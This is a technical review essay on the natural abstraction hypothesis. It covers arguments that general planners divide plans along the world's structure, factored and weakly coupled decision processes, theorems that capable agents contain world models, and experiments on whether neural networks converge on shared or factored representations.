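Most of the planners described so far got their hierarchy from a programmer, or from a description of the problem that was already divided into variables. A more general planner has only a world model and a goal. John Wentworth and Thane Ruthenis have both given reasons to expect such a planner to divide its plans where the world divides. Put together, their argument has four premises:

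1. Distant parts of the world affect one another only through a few summaries.
2. A world model that predicts well represents those summaries.
3. A planner searching the model uses the summaries as subgoals and as guides to where to look, whatever its final goal is.
4. Each subgoal concerns one part of the world, so the plan acts on one part at a time and has few side effects on the others.

The argument can fail even in a world that divides cleanly, because a goal can connect things that physics keeps apart.

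### Search that works for many goals

In 2022, Wentworth described general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for achieving it. He thought humans rarely plan by proposing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, though many people imagine search that way. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries, for example, first looks for a free hour, then picks the shop closest to where they will be, and leaves the exact route for later.

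Computer scientists call this technique problem relaxation. As in ABSTRIPS, the planner first solves an easier version of the problem, without most of the constraints, then adds them back. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit. The line's length is a rough guide to which corridors to try first.

Guides like these depend a lot on the environment but not much on the goal. A busy person should start by looking for a free slot whether planning a holiday or a workout. Wentworth gave two reasons. First, plans made in the same environment face the same stable constraints, such as physical laws and limited money, and the same few constraints tend to be the tightest. Second, if distant parts of the world interact only through a few summaries, then controlling those summaries helps with many different goals.

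He expected training to produce this kind of search because training tends to favour compact solutions. One routine that accepts any goal can also call itself on subgoals. For example, to plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan how to reach Sacramento. This reasoning applies only to systems that face varied enough problems, because a system that always faces the same few tasks could do just as well with memorised responses.

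### Planning backwards from the goal

Ruthenis reached a similar view by comparing planning with inference. In *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, he noted that people who draw conclusions from evidence work from effects back to causes. A reader might work back from a news article to the journalist who wrote it, and then to the events it describes. A person making a plan also works backward, but from an effect they want. To be at her desk by nine, Ann has to be across the river by 8:40, so she has to reach the tunnel by 8:30, so she has to leave home at eight.

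If planning and inference follow the same causal links, they should pass through the same summaries. Ruthenis added that both involve compression. An agent has to fit its observations into a model of limited size and turn the future it wants into the few actions available to it. Doing either perfectly would require an agent as big as the universe, so he looked to natural abstractions for a theory of how to approximate both.

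In *Convergence Towards World-Models*, Ruthenis explained why a planner needs the approximation. To control something distant, an agent has to account for everything else that affects it along the way. If each variable depends on three others one step earlier, a variable ten steps ahead can depend on up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 present variables. The planner can ignore most of these only if their influences reliably cancel out or combine into a few summaries.

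The comparison with inference has limits. Readers of Ruthenis's post gave the example of cryptography, where an attacker trying to produce a particular scrambled output may have no intermediate steps to aim for. Ruthenis agreed that inverting what the environment does can be very hard.

Another reader observed that a planner trying to maximise expected utility puts as much probability as it can on the best outcome, rather than trying to reproduce a range of outcomes. Inference has to keep track of more possibilities, as when a doctor who sees a fever must consider every illness that could have caused it. Someone who wants a warm room needs only one working heater. A planner may therefore use much less of the model's structure than the model needs for prediction.

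Ruthenis also described how a planner could keep an outdated structure. An agent learns rules for acting while its world model is still incomplete. If an early rule controls a nearby variable that usually goes along with reward, it may capture most of the reward. A later rule aimed at the real source of the reward would then add little, and may never replace the early one. Such a planner would inherit the divisions of the world model it had when it learned the early rule, even if its present model is better.

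### The cake and the restaurant

In January 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell claimed that subgoals carry implicit constraints that final goals lack. Suppose a baker cares only about baking one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker doesn't care if the oven melts. But melting the oven or smashing the eggs while fetching cocoa powder would stop the baker from making the cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore implicitly includes not damaging whatever the other subgoals need.

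The same idea applies to several people working in a restaurant. The staff may have different final goals, but many of their subgoals depend on the same things, such as a working stove and a clear floor. Someone who protects those things will mostly stay out of everyone's way without knowing their final goals. Wentworth and Lorell suggested doing the same for common subgoals throughout the world, and asked whether a mind needs an ordinary final goal.

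Max Harms replied that the restraint covers only goals the planner shares. The baker protects the eggs because the cake needs them, but has no reason to protect a neighbour's piano. This follows from what a subgoal is, so it is a serious objection to expecting the structure of plans alone to limit side effects. A planner that expects to receive many different goals later has reason to protect more, because it doesn't know what it will need. Even then, it has no reason to protect something that none of those goals would use.

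Algon, another commenter, objected that subgoals often do not look like natural abstractions. For example, opening a jammed drawer may require lifting its left corner while pushing a particular spot on the back. No other plan is likely to need that subgoal, and a model that represented the drawer only as "open" or "closed" would not contain it.

Tailcalled objected that adversaries break the containment between parts. Parts often interact weakly only under typical disturbances, and an adversary can choose an atypical one. For example, a majority vote among three stored copies protects a bit against independent errors, but not against an attacker who can change any two copies. A planner facing an opponent therefore has to model details that it could otherwise ignore.

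### Local links and shared values

Many planners choose between actions with uncertain results by using a value function, which gives the total reward expected from each state onward, usually giving later rewards less weight. If the value of a state were the sum of separate values for its parts, a planner could judge what happens to each part without looking at the others. Koller and Parr (1999) argued in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* that the value function does not generally keep the structure of the process it describes.

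*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, by Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, gives a standard example in which an administrator looks after computers connected in a ring. Each computer is directly affected by the condition of only two computers, itself and the one before it, and the administrator earns a reward for each computer that is working. Both the dynamics and the rewards therefore divide into parts that involve only one or two computers each.

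The values do not inherit the model's structure. If nobody reboots it, a working computer has a 95% chance of working at the next step if its neighbour is working, and a 47.5% chance if its neighbour has failed. For a computer that has already failed, the chances are 4.75% and about 2.4%. Being in working order therefore adds about 90 percentage points if the neighbour is working and 45 if it has failed, so the administrator can't value a computer without checking its neighbour. The neighbour's future depends on the computer before it, and so on. Looking two steps ahead involves three computers, and looking nine steps ahead involves all the computers in a ring of ten.

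In general, according to Koller and Parr (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, the value function ends up depending on every variable that influences a reward, directly or indirectly. They also thought that value functions are often close to a sum of simple pieces, since many of the indirect influences are weak. Guestrin and colleagues used such sums to plan in problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. If their procedure settles on a policy, the value lost compared with the best policy is at most

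2γβ/(1 − γ)

where β is the largest error the approximation makes in one step, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the loss is at most 3.8, while a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 20. A value function that nearly splits can therefore be good enough, but small errors can add up over a long future.

A summary that predicts well under an agent's current policy may also be a poor guide to improving that policy. Koller and Parr gave the example of four positions in a row, with a reward for being in either of the middle two. An agent that always tries to move right spends 89% of its time at the right-hand end. They approximated the positions' values with a smooth curve, fitting it most closely where the agent spends most of its time. The curve was so wrong about the left-hand end that the planner's next policy was always to move left.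 The reverse error then made it switch back to always moving right, and it alternated between the two policies forever. When they weighted all four positions equally in the fit, the planner found the best policy.

### Two rooms and one fuel tank

In the ring of computers, influence spreads between the parts, but a goal can connect even parts that don't influence each other at all. Suppose two rooms have a perfectly insulated wall between them. If the goal is for both rooms to be at 20 degrees, a planner can heat each one separately. If the goal is only for the rooms to be at the same temperature, the right setting for one depends on the other. The planner can go back to handling each room separately by choosing a common target first, but the physics of the rooms doesn't determine that target.

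A shared budget has a similar effect. Suppose both heaters draw on one tank containing four units of fuel. In room A, the first unit is worth 10 points of comfort, the second 7 and the third 4. In room B, the units are worth 8, 5 and 2. Planned separately, each room would burn three units, for a total of six, which is more than the tank holds. The best plan gives each room two units, for a total of 30 points. Heating room A leaves less fuel for room B, even though no heat passes between them.

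Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998), in *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, studied problems of this kind, where tasks are independent except for shared resources. They observed that such tasks still have "strongly interacting solutions". Their method first calculates how much each task could achieve alone with every possible amount of the resource. It then assigns units one at a time, each to the task that would gain most from it. After each round of actions, it reallocates the remaining units based on the results.

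They tested this on a simplified air campaign, in which planes carry a limited number of weapons to many targets. An exact method took about ten minutes with 5 targets and 50 weapons, and up to six hours with 6 targets and 60 weapons. Their method took about 35 minutes with 1,000 targets, 10,000 weapons and 100 planes. Its plans were close to the best possible on small problems, where cruder methods also did well, and much better than the cruder methods' plans on large problems.

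The method is not optimal in general, because it values each task's share as if that share were final. In the two rooms, a planner should account for the chance that the sun will warm room A by noon and leave spare fuel for room B. To calculate the value of being able to reassign that fuel, the planner has to consider both rooms together.

Another approach is to put a price on the resource. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) uses this technique, called Lagrangian relaxation, for systems that learn by trial and error. If the rooms burn x and y units, the tank holds b units and the price is λ per unit, the planner maximises

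λb + [value of x in room A − λx] + [value of y in room B − λy]

Each bracket involves only one room. At a price of 4.5, each room burns the two units worth more than 4.5 to it. The total is again 30, and each room's decision depends on the other room only through the price. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) credits Adelman and Mersereau (2008) with this way of splitting the value function and describes the shared limits as the only obstacle to treating the processes separately.

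The price works here because each extra unit of fuel is worth less than the one before. Suppose instead that each room has a stove that burns either three units a day or none, and a day's heating is worth 12 points in either room. The tank still provides four units a day, and unused fuel cannot be saved for the next day. At any price below 4 points per unit, both stoves are worth lighting, which would take six units. At any price above 4, neither is. At exactly 4, lighting a stove is no better or worse than leaving it off, so someone still has to decide which room gets the fuel.

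The formula also overestimates the best possible score. At a price of 4, it gives 16 points a day, but only one stove can run, so the true maximum is 12. *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains such gaps for a related method, which enforces the shared limit only on long-run averages, not at every moment. If unused fuel carried over, four stoves could be lit every three days, for an average of 16 points a day.

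The gap shrinks with more rooms. In a hundred rooms, 200 units a day could light 66 stoves for 792 points, compared with an estimate of 800. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of problems, in which certain policies approach the best possible performance exponentially fast as the system grows. It also notes that using prices gives looser estimates than a method based on linear programming, but takes less computation.

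A price is a summary in the sense used in the theory of natural abstractions, since one number replaces everything about room B that matters for planning room A. But the price depends on the goal. Suppose someone wants to dry laundry in room B, which raises the value of its three units to 12, 9 and 6. At the old price of 4.5, the plans for the two rooms would use five units in total, which is too many. The price has to rise above 6, although nothing about how either room heats or cools has changed. A model of the rooms doesn't contain the price, so a planner has to work it out again for each new goal.

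Shared budgets support Wentworth's view that planners can use the same guides for many goals, because a person who is short of time or money is short of it for every plan. But they weaken the inheritance argument's claim that each subgoal affects only one part of the world, because an hour or dollar spent on one part is unavailable for the rest.

### Predicting without separate parts

The argument also assumes that a model that predicts the parts well stores them in a form the planner can use. Suppose the two insulated rooms each lose 10% of their extra warmth to the outside every hour. One model stores each room's temperature in degrees above the outdoor temperature. Another stores the sum and difference of those two numbers. Both models make the same predictions, and in both, each stored number shrinks by 10% an hour, whatever the other one is.

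The models differ once a planner can act. Heating either room changes one number in the first model but both numbers in the second. This gives an agent a reason to prefer the division into rooms, whereas a passive observer has no such reason. If the rooms cooled at different rates, that division would also be better for prediction, because the sum and the difference would no longer change independently.

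Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see its current state completely. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of conditions to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its probability of achieving each of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

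The proof recovers the agent's world model from its choices. Suppose a robot can climb a slippery ramp on 70% of its attempts, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer tells it to either press a red button and then succeed on at most k of its next ten attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed on more than k. When k is 6, the "at most" option has a 35% chance of success, so a good agent presses blue. When k is 7, that option has a 62% chance, so the agent presses red. The observer can infer from this switch that the agent expects about seven successes in ten.

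With more attempts, the estimate becomes more precise. If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the ramp, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 100 reveals the probability to within about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 90% reveals it to within 0.02 if its goals have a depth of 10,000. But an agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a world model, and Richens and colleagues proved that its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

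They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

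These results make it harder to believe that a very general agent could manage without knowledge of how the world works. But the recovered model is a list of probabilities for moving between complete states. If each of the two rooms has ten possible temperatures, the list covers 100 combined states. An agent that stored all 100 as unrelated entries could choose the same actions as one that stored the rooms separately, so the procedure would recover the same list from both. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

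They also gave an example in which the list doesn't determine the structure. If a state consists of two variables, X and Y, an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing whether, within each moment, X affects Y or Y affects X, because almost any list of probabilities fits both. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must learn such causal facts. An agent therefore needs to know less about structure to pursue many goals in one environment than to cope with many environments.

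An observer who already knew the variables could look for parts in the recovered list by checking which variables change independently. The weak links, which in Simon's theory control how the system behaves in the long run, would be the hardest to detect. Suppose a door between two rooms opens on only 1% of attempts. For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 100, the theorem's error limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the door's 0.01 chance of opening. The agent might treat the door as if it never opened and still meet the theorem's conditions. Reducing the limit to 0.001 would require goals of depth 22,000.

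A model can also be accurate about some things and wrong about others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered a less than optimal agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the present state. They proved that for any failure rate below 100%, some goals are deep enough to make the agent fail at least that often. They therefore checked the agent's model one transition at a time. For the ramp, a failure rate of 1% on suitable goals of depth 100 gives an error of at most 0.007, compared with 0.065 from the original theorem. But the check requires knowing the true probability in advance. The "pieces" in the title are transitions that the agent models well, and they need not belong to the same subsystem.

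*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to a theorem about how an agent organises what it knows. It considers agents that do well on average at families of prediction tasks, each reduced to a choice between two bets. If enough of the bets have a clearly better side, the agent's memory has to distinguish any situations that call for different predictions. A memory with a separate label for every complete situation would meet this requirement, so the requirement alone does not force an agent to store the parts of the world separately.

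## Evidence from trained networks and human planning

No theorem so far shows that a system that predicts well must store the world as separate parts, so experiments are needed to find out whether real systems do. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized the lack of major tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since such tests had been the original reason for developing the theory. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. He ran experiments to guide his own work and thought that proving the case to outsiders could wait.

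Since then, the research programme has mostly produced more theory. The outputs listed in Shallow Review's entry, *Natural Abstractions*, include natural latents, condensation and Rosas's work on symmetry. Machine learning researchers ran the large experiments to find out whether networks converge, and most of their results bear only on that question. A few experiments test the hypothesis more directly by looking for separate parts inside a network.

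### Do vision and language models agree?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with images and text corresponding to different kinds of shadow.

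The individual numbers in a representation mean different things in different networks, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, counting each image and its caption as the same item. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

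Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks matched each other more closely.

Their theoretical argument is about contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell whether two observations come from nearby moments or unrelated ones. An ideal learner of this kind arranges its observations so that the similarity between any two equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

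PMI(a,b) = log₂ (P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)))

Suppose snow and sleds each appear in 1% of scenes, and appear together in 0.5%. That is 50 times as often as if they were independent, so their pointwise mutual information is about 5.6 bits. A photographer and a writer who recorded every scene without losing any information would record the same frequencies, so networks trained on the photographs and on the descriptions would learn the same similarities.

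Real photographs and descriptions lose information. For example, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that engineers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could make the systems converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. A wide network represents each input with thousands of numbers, and with only 1,024 inputs, some patterns in those numbers will match another network's by chance. Depth can also make networks look more alike, because researchers usually report the pair of layers that matches best, and two networks with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs to choose from.

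To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of layers. They then counted only the part of the original score above what shuffled data would normally produce.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

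The second half of that conclusion may be too strong. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction can itself remove a trend when applied to the best score over all layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared the models at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the whole pattern.

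Shi and colleagues were more sceptical of another argument for large-scale agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations between inputs from the exact distances, and compares minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs using the smallest total length of links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the evidence from neighbours.

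Networks can also be similar before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had a CKA score of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Networks with similar designs process the same text in similar ways even when their parameters are random, so a high score is not enough to show that they have learned the same concepts.

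### Broad categories and fine detail

With only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may agree on an image's neighbours because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million images and captions. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, for example, a vision model may now find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

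Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score between a vision model and a language model was also stable when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Shi and colleagues therefore attributed at least part of the fall to the change of scale. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are far closer to the original image than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the models have to agree about much finer distinctions in the larger test.

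The two groups mostly agree about what happens to the scores, but disagree about how closely models must match to count as having converged. Koepke and colleagues think a shared representation would have to include the fine detail. They also gave the language models much longer captions, in case the shorter ones had left out that detail. Agreement between the language and vision models improved, but levelled off at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two vision models.

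Another test used only the strongest directions of variation in each representation. With three directions, the correlation between the two models' rankings of distances was 0.75. Adding the weaker directions lowered it to 0.55, even though the detail in those directions was similar across vision models.

This pattern fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better than it fits the idea of one complete shared representation. The hypothesis predicts that different minds will share a few broad summaries but allows them to differ in the details. But the pattern would be hard to reconcile with the hypothesis if the details that vision models share with each other were also useful summaries of the world, because the summaries a mind finds would then depend on whether it learned from text or images.

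Later work suggests that poor captions hid some of the agreement. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) tested 21 language models on several sets of images. The correlation between a model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the clarity of captions seems to matter more than their length.

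With good captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Most of the agreement on the Wikipedia images was in about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. That is roughly what we would expect if a small summary carried the shared information. However, this study again used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so it tested coarse agreement and does not answer the objection about detail.

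The training method also matters. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) used a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns by predicting representations instead of words or pixels. A text model of this kind with 109 million parameters matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. If networks converge simply because they become more capable, the much larger language models should have matched them better.

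All these networks learned from pictures that people chose to take or text that people chose to write, so their agreement is weaker evidence about minds in general than a similar result from networks trained on, say, raw sonar recordings would be. The evidence also doesn't cover models that predict the effects of actions, which a planner would need. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored.

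### Translation without a dictionary

A stricter test of agreement is to translate one network's representations into another's without any matching pairs to learn from. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator, vec2vec, that does this for models that represent the meaning of short texts.

Jha and colleagues gave the translator a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, computed from different texts. They trained it to meet three main requirements: its translations had to be hard to distinguish from the second model's real embeddings, translating an embedding there and back had to return the original, and embeddings that were close together had to stay close together. When they removed the second or third requirement, the translations they tested picked out the right text no better than random guessing.

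They then translated the embedding of a new text and checked whether the nearest embedding from the second model was of the same text. The table shows how often it was, for the worst and best pairs of models.

| Test | Number of candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Text models, on the kind of text used in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Text models, on tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Text models, on medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 100% |
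| A text model and CLIP, which also learned from images | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

The high scores mean that the arrangement of the points was similar enough in both models to identify individual texts. This slightly eases the worry that no one could translate an AI system's concepts. But the models in the first row all learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, so similar arrangements are less surprising. Training the translator was also unreliable, and Jha and colleagues chose the best of several attempts. In the one pair of models they tested with fewer embeddings, the translator matched texts correctly 1% of the time with 10,000 embeddings from the first model, compared with 81% with 50,000.

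Neither this test nor the neighbour scores show whether the networks contain a natural latent, because two networks could have very similar representations without containing one.

### Five processes in one stream of symbols

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested directly whether a network divides its model of the world into parts. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict a stream of symbols that five hidden processes produced together. Three of the processes had three possible outputs each and the other two had four, and each combination of outputs had its own symbol, making 432 symbols. Nothing in the symbols indicated that there were five processes.

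A good predictor has to keep track of the hidden state of each process. This takes two numbers per process, so a network that treats the five processes separately needs ten, while one that tracks the probability of every combination of hidden states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The two methods predict equally well if the processes are independent given the symbols seen so far.

The transformers learned to track each process separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, whereas tracking the combinations would have required about 135. The numbers for different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so the network could update one without disturbing the others. A larger transformer did the same, even though its 480 dimensions left plenty of room to track every combination. So did a transformer trained on processes that influenced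 each other in a chain but were still independent given the symbols.

Shai and colleagues then made separate tracking less accurate by replacing some of the symbols with random ones. A symbol that is very unlikely for one process is now evidence that the whole symbol is random and so gives no information about the other four processes either. A perfect predictor therefore can't treat the processes separately. At every noise level, the transformers still began by compressing their activity to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and became more accurate, but when one symbol in five was random, they stayed close to tracking the processes separately throughout training.

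This is better evidence for the hypothesis than similarity scores are, because it shows a network finding parts that nobody had specified for it. It also suggests that networks do this because representing the parts separately takes far fewer dimensions. The main limitation is that the experimenters built the data from separate processes, so the result supports the claim that networks find a clean division where one exists, but gives no evidence about how often the real world has one. The older recurrent networks they tested also learned to separate the processes, though larger ones did so less clearly.

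### Predicting orbits without forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would also progress from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in systems outside its training data.

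They then trained it a little further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it predicted were badly wrong, although a network that already represented distances and masses should have been able to infer them from those examples. The formula that best fitted its predictions did not resemble Newton's law, and it differed between samples of solar systems, as if the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

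Their general method is to teach a network a new task from a few examples and see which situations it treats alike. In Othello, for example, two different board positions can allow the same legal moves. Networks trained to predict moves tended to treat such positions as the same, even when the new task depended on where the pieces were. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict a legal next move, but planning ahead requires knowing the whole board.

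*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps of points, which made it impossible to calculate accurate distances or forces.

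Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the planet's whole past path, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the planet's most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton did. A fairly small design change determined which summaries the network learned from the same kind of data.

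### Why good prediction leaves the parts undecided

Kepler's and Newton's descriptions can contain the same information. For a planet moving in a plane around a sun of known mass, Newton's description uses four numbers, two for the planet's position and two for its velocity. Kepler's also uses four, which give the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. If we know which direction the planet travels around the ellipse, each set of four determines the other, so both give the same predictions for an undisturbed planet.

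Newton's numbers and Kepler's behave differently when something disturbs the planet. A sudden push changes the planet's velocity but not its position, while it can change all four of Kepler's numbers at once, much as heating one of the two insulated rooms changes both the sum and the difference of their temperatures. Training a network to predict undisturbed orbits rewards only accurate predictions, so it doesn't directly favor Newton's numbers.

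*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this kind of problem is common. It hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are both "fractured", meaning that information that belongs together is scattered over several places, and "entangled", meaning that behaviours that should be independent affect each other. An accounting program that always gave the right totals would still be fractured if it contained five copies of the same tax rule, and entangled if editing one copy changed the dates on the invoices.

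*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains why ordinary tests may not reveal this. Two representations can be equivalent on all the data a network normally receives but lead to different predictions about what would happen after an intervention. The accountant in the example would find the extra copies of the tax rule only when the tax changed.

The orbit results conflict less with those of Shai and colleagues than they appear to. The five hidden processes were separate, and a network could use over 200 fewer dimensions by representing them separately. A planet's position and velocity constantly affect each other, so the orbit experiments tested which variables a network uses to describe a single closely connected system. Together, the results suggest that training for prediction favours keeping separate systems apart, but gives much less reason to expect networks to agree on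 how to describe each one. The fractured representation hypothesis is a more direct challenge, because it predicts that networks will often mix up things that are separate in the world.

### Planning with objects

Researchers can test whether planners benefit from separate parts by building the parts into a world model and comparing it with models that lack them. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such model, FIOC-WM, which learns from video of simulated robots. It first divides each scene into objects, then separates each object's properties that stay the same, such as colour and mass, from those that change, such as position.

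The model assumes that an object mostly follows its own rule, and that only a few objects affect each other at any moment. Leaving out random noise, it predicts the changing properties dᵢ of object i as

dᵢ(t+1) = f_self(object i, action) + Σ f_inter(object i, object j)

where the sum includes only the objects that are interacting with object i at time t. This is close to Simon's near-decomposability, except that the links between parts are occasional instead of constantly weak. A kettle on a counter affects almost nothing until a robot's arm touches it.

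The planner uses these interactions as subgoals. To move the kettle to the stove, a high-level policy first chooses contact between the arm and the kettle, then contact between the kettle and the stove. A low-level policy produces the movements. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and because each pair either interacts or doesn't, there are about 35 trillion possible combinations. The high-level policy changes only one interaction at a time, so it has at most 45 choices at each step. It narrows these further by first picking one or two objects to focus on.

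On simulated robotics tasks, FIOC-WM needed less practice than other world models to learn a good policy, and its policies worked better in new situations. This supports the claim that a planner gains from a model divided into objects. It is weaker evidence that planners will divide the world this way on their own, because the designers chose in advance to divide the model into objects and to use interactions as subgoals.

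Vafa and colleagues found a related benefit in networks with no built-in parts. Networks that were better at treating situations with the same true state alike, and those with different states differently, also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on that state. A good internal description therefore seems most useful when the task changes, which is also when planners most need one.

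People are a useful comparison because nobody programmed their planning hierarchies. Sokoban players divide mazes into rooms and tunnels, which fits the claim that planners follow the structure of the world. But this does not show whether a player uses the same division for every goal or simplifies the maze differently for each one. To find out, an experimenter could keep the maze the same, change the goal, and ask players afterwards which obstacles they remember. If they remember only the obstacles that mattered for the latest goal, their simplified maze depends on the goal as well as the walls.

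Subgoals allow a similar test. Suppose a maze consists of two rooms of 25 squares each, joined by one doorway. Of the 1,225 pairs of squares, 625 are in different rooms, so about half of all possible journeys go through the doorway. The shape of the maze makes the doorway a useful subgoal, whatever the player is trying to do. If people choose such places before they know where they have to go, that supports the inheritance argument. If they choose them only once they have a destination in the other room, they may be working out subgoals anew for each task.

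## Whether the decomposition belongs to the world or the observer

The doorway between two rooms of a maze stays in the same place whatever a player wants, but the player's simplified map of the maze may change with the goal. Other summaries also raise the question of whether they depend only on the world or partly on the observer. Very different minds should find the same summaries if the world alone determines them, but if the observer matters too, agreement depends on how alike the observers are.

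### Realist, relative and middle views

Realists think that minds discover efficient summaries that already exist in the world. Ruthenis took this view in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, though only "to a certain significant extent". In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described abstraction as mostly about the structure of the world, separate from how a mind is organised. He made this distinction so that the claim that minds come to reflect the world's structure would not be true by definition.

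A realist has to explain why people sometimes divide the world differently. Some biblical texts seem to class whales as fish, for example, while biologists class them as mammals. Wentworth answered that both groupings are real and that they overlap. Someone studying the shape of a whale's body learns more by comparing it with fish, while someone studying its metabolism or genes learns more by comparing it with mammals. In his account, people choose which grouping to use according to their purpose, but the groupings exist regardless of that purpose.

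According to the relative view, summaries depend on an observer's senses, precision, computing power and interests. Pressure is a useful summary of a gas, but it doesn't show where any particular molecule is, so an observer who cared only about one molecule might seem to need a different summary. Wentworth replied that the gas is chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements, nobody can predict where the molecule will be much later any better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow.

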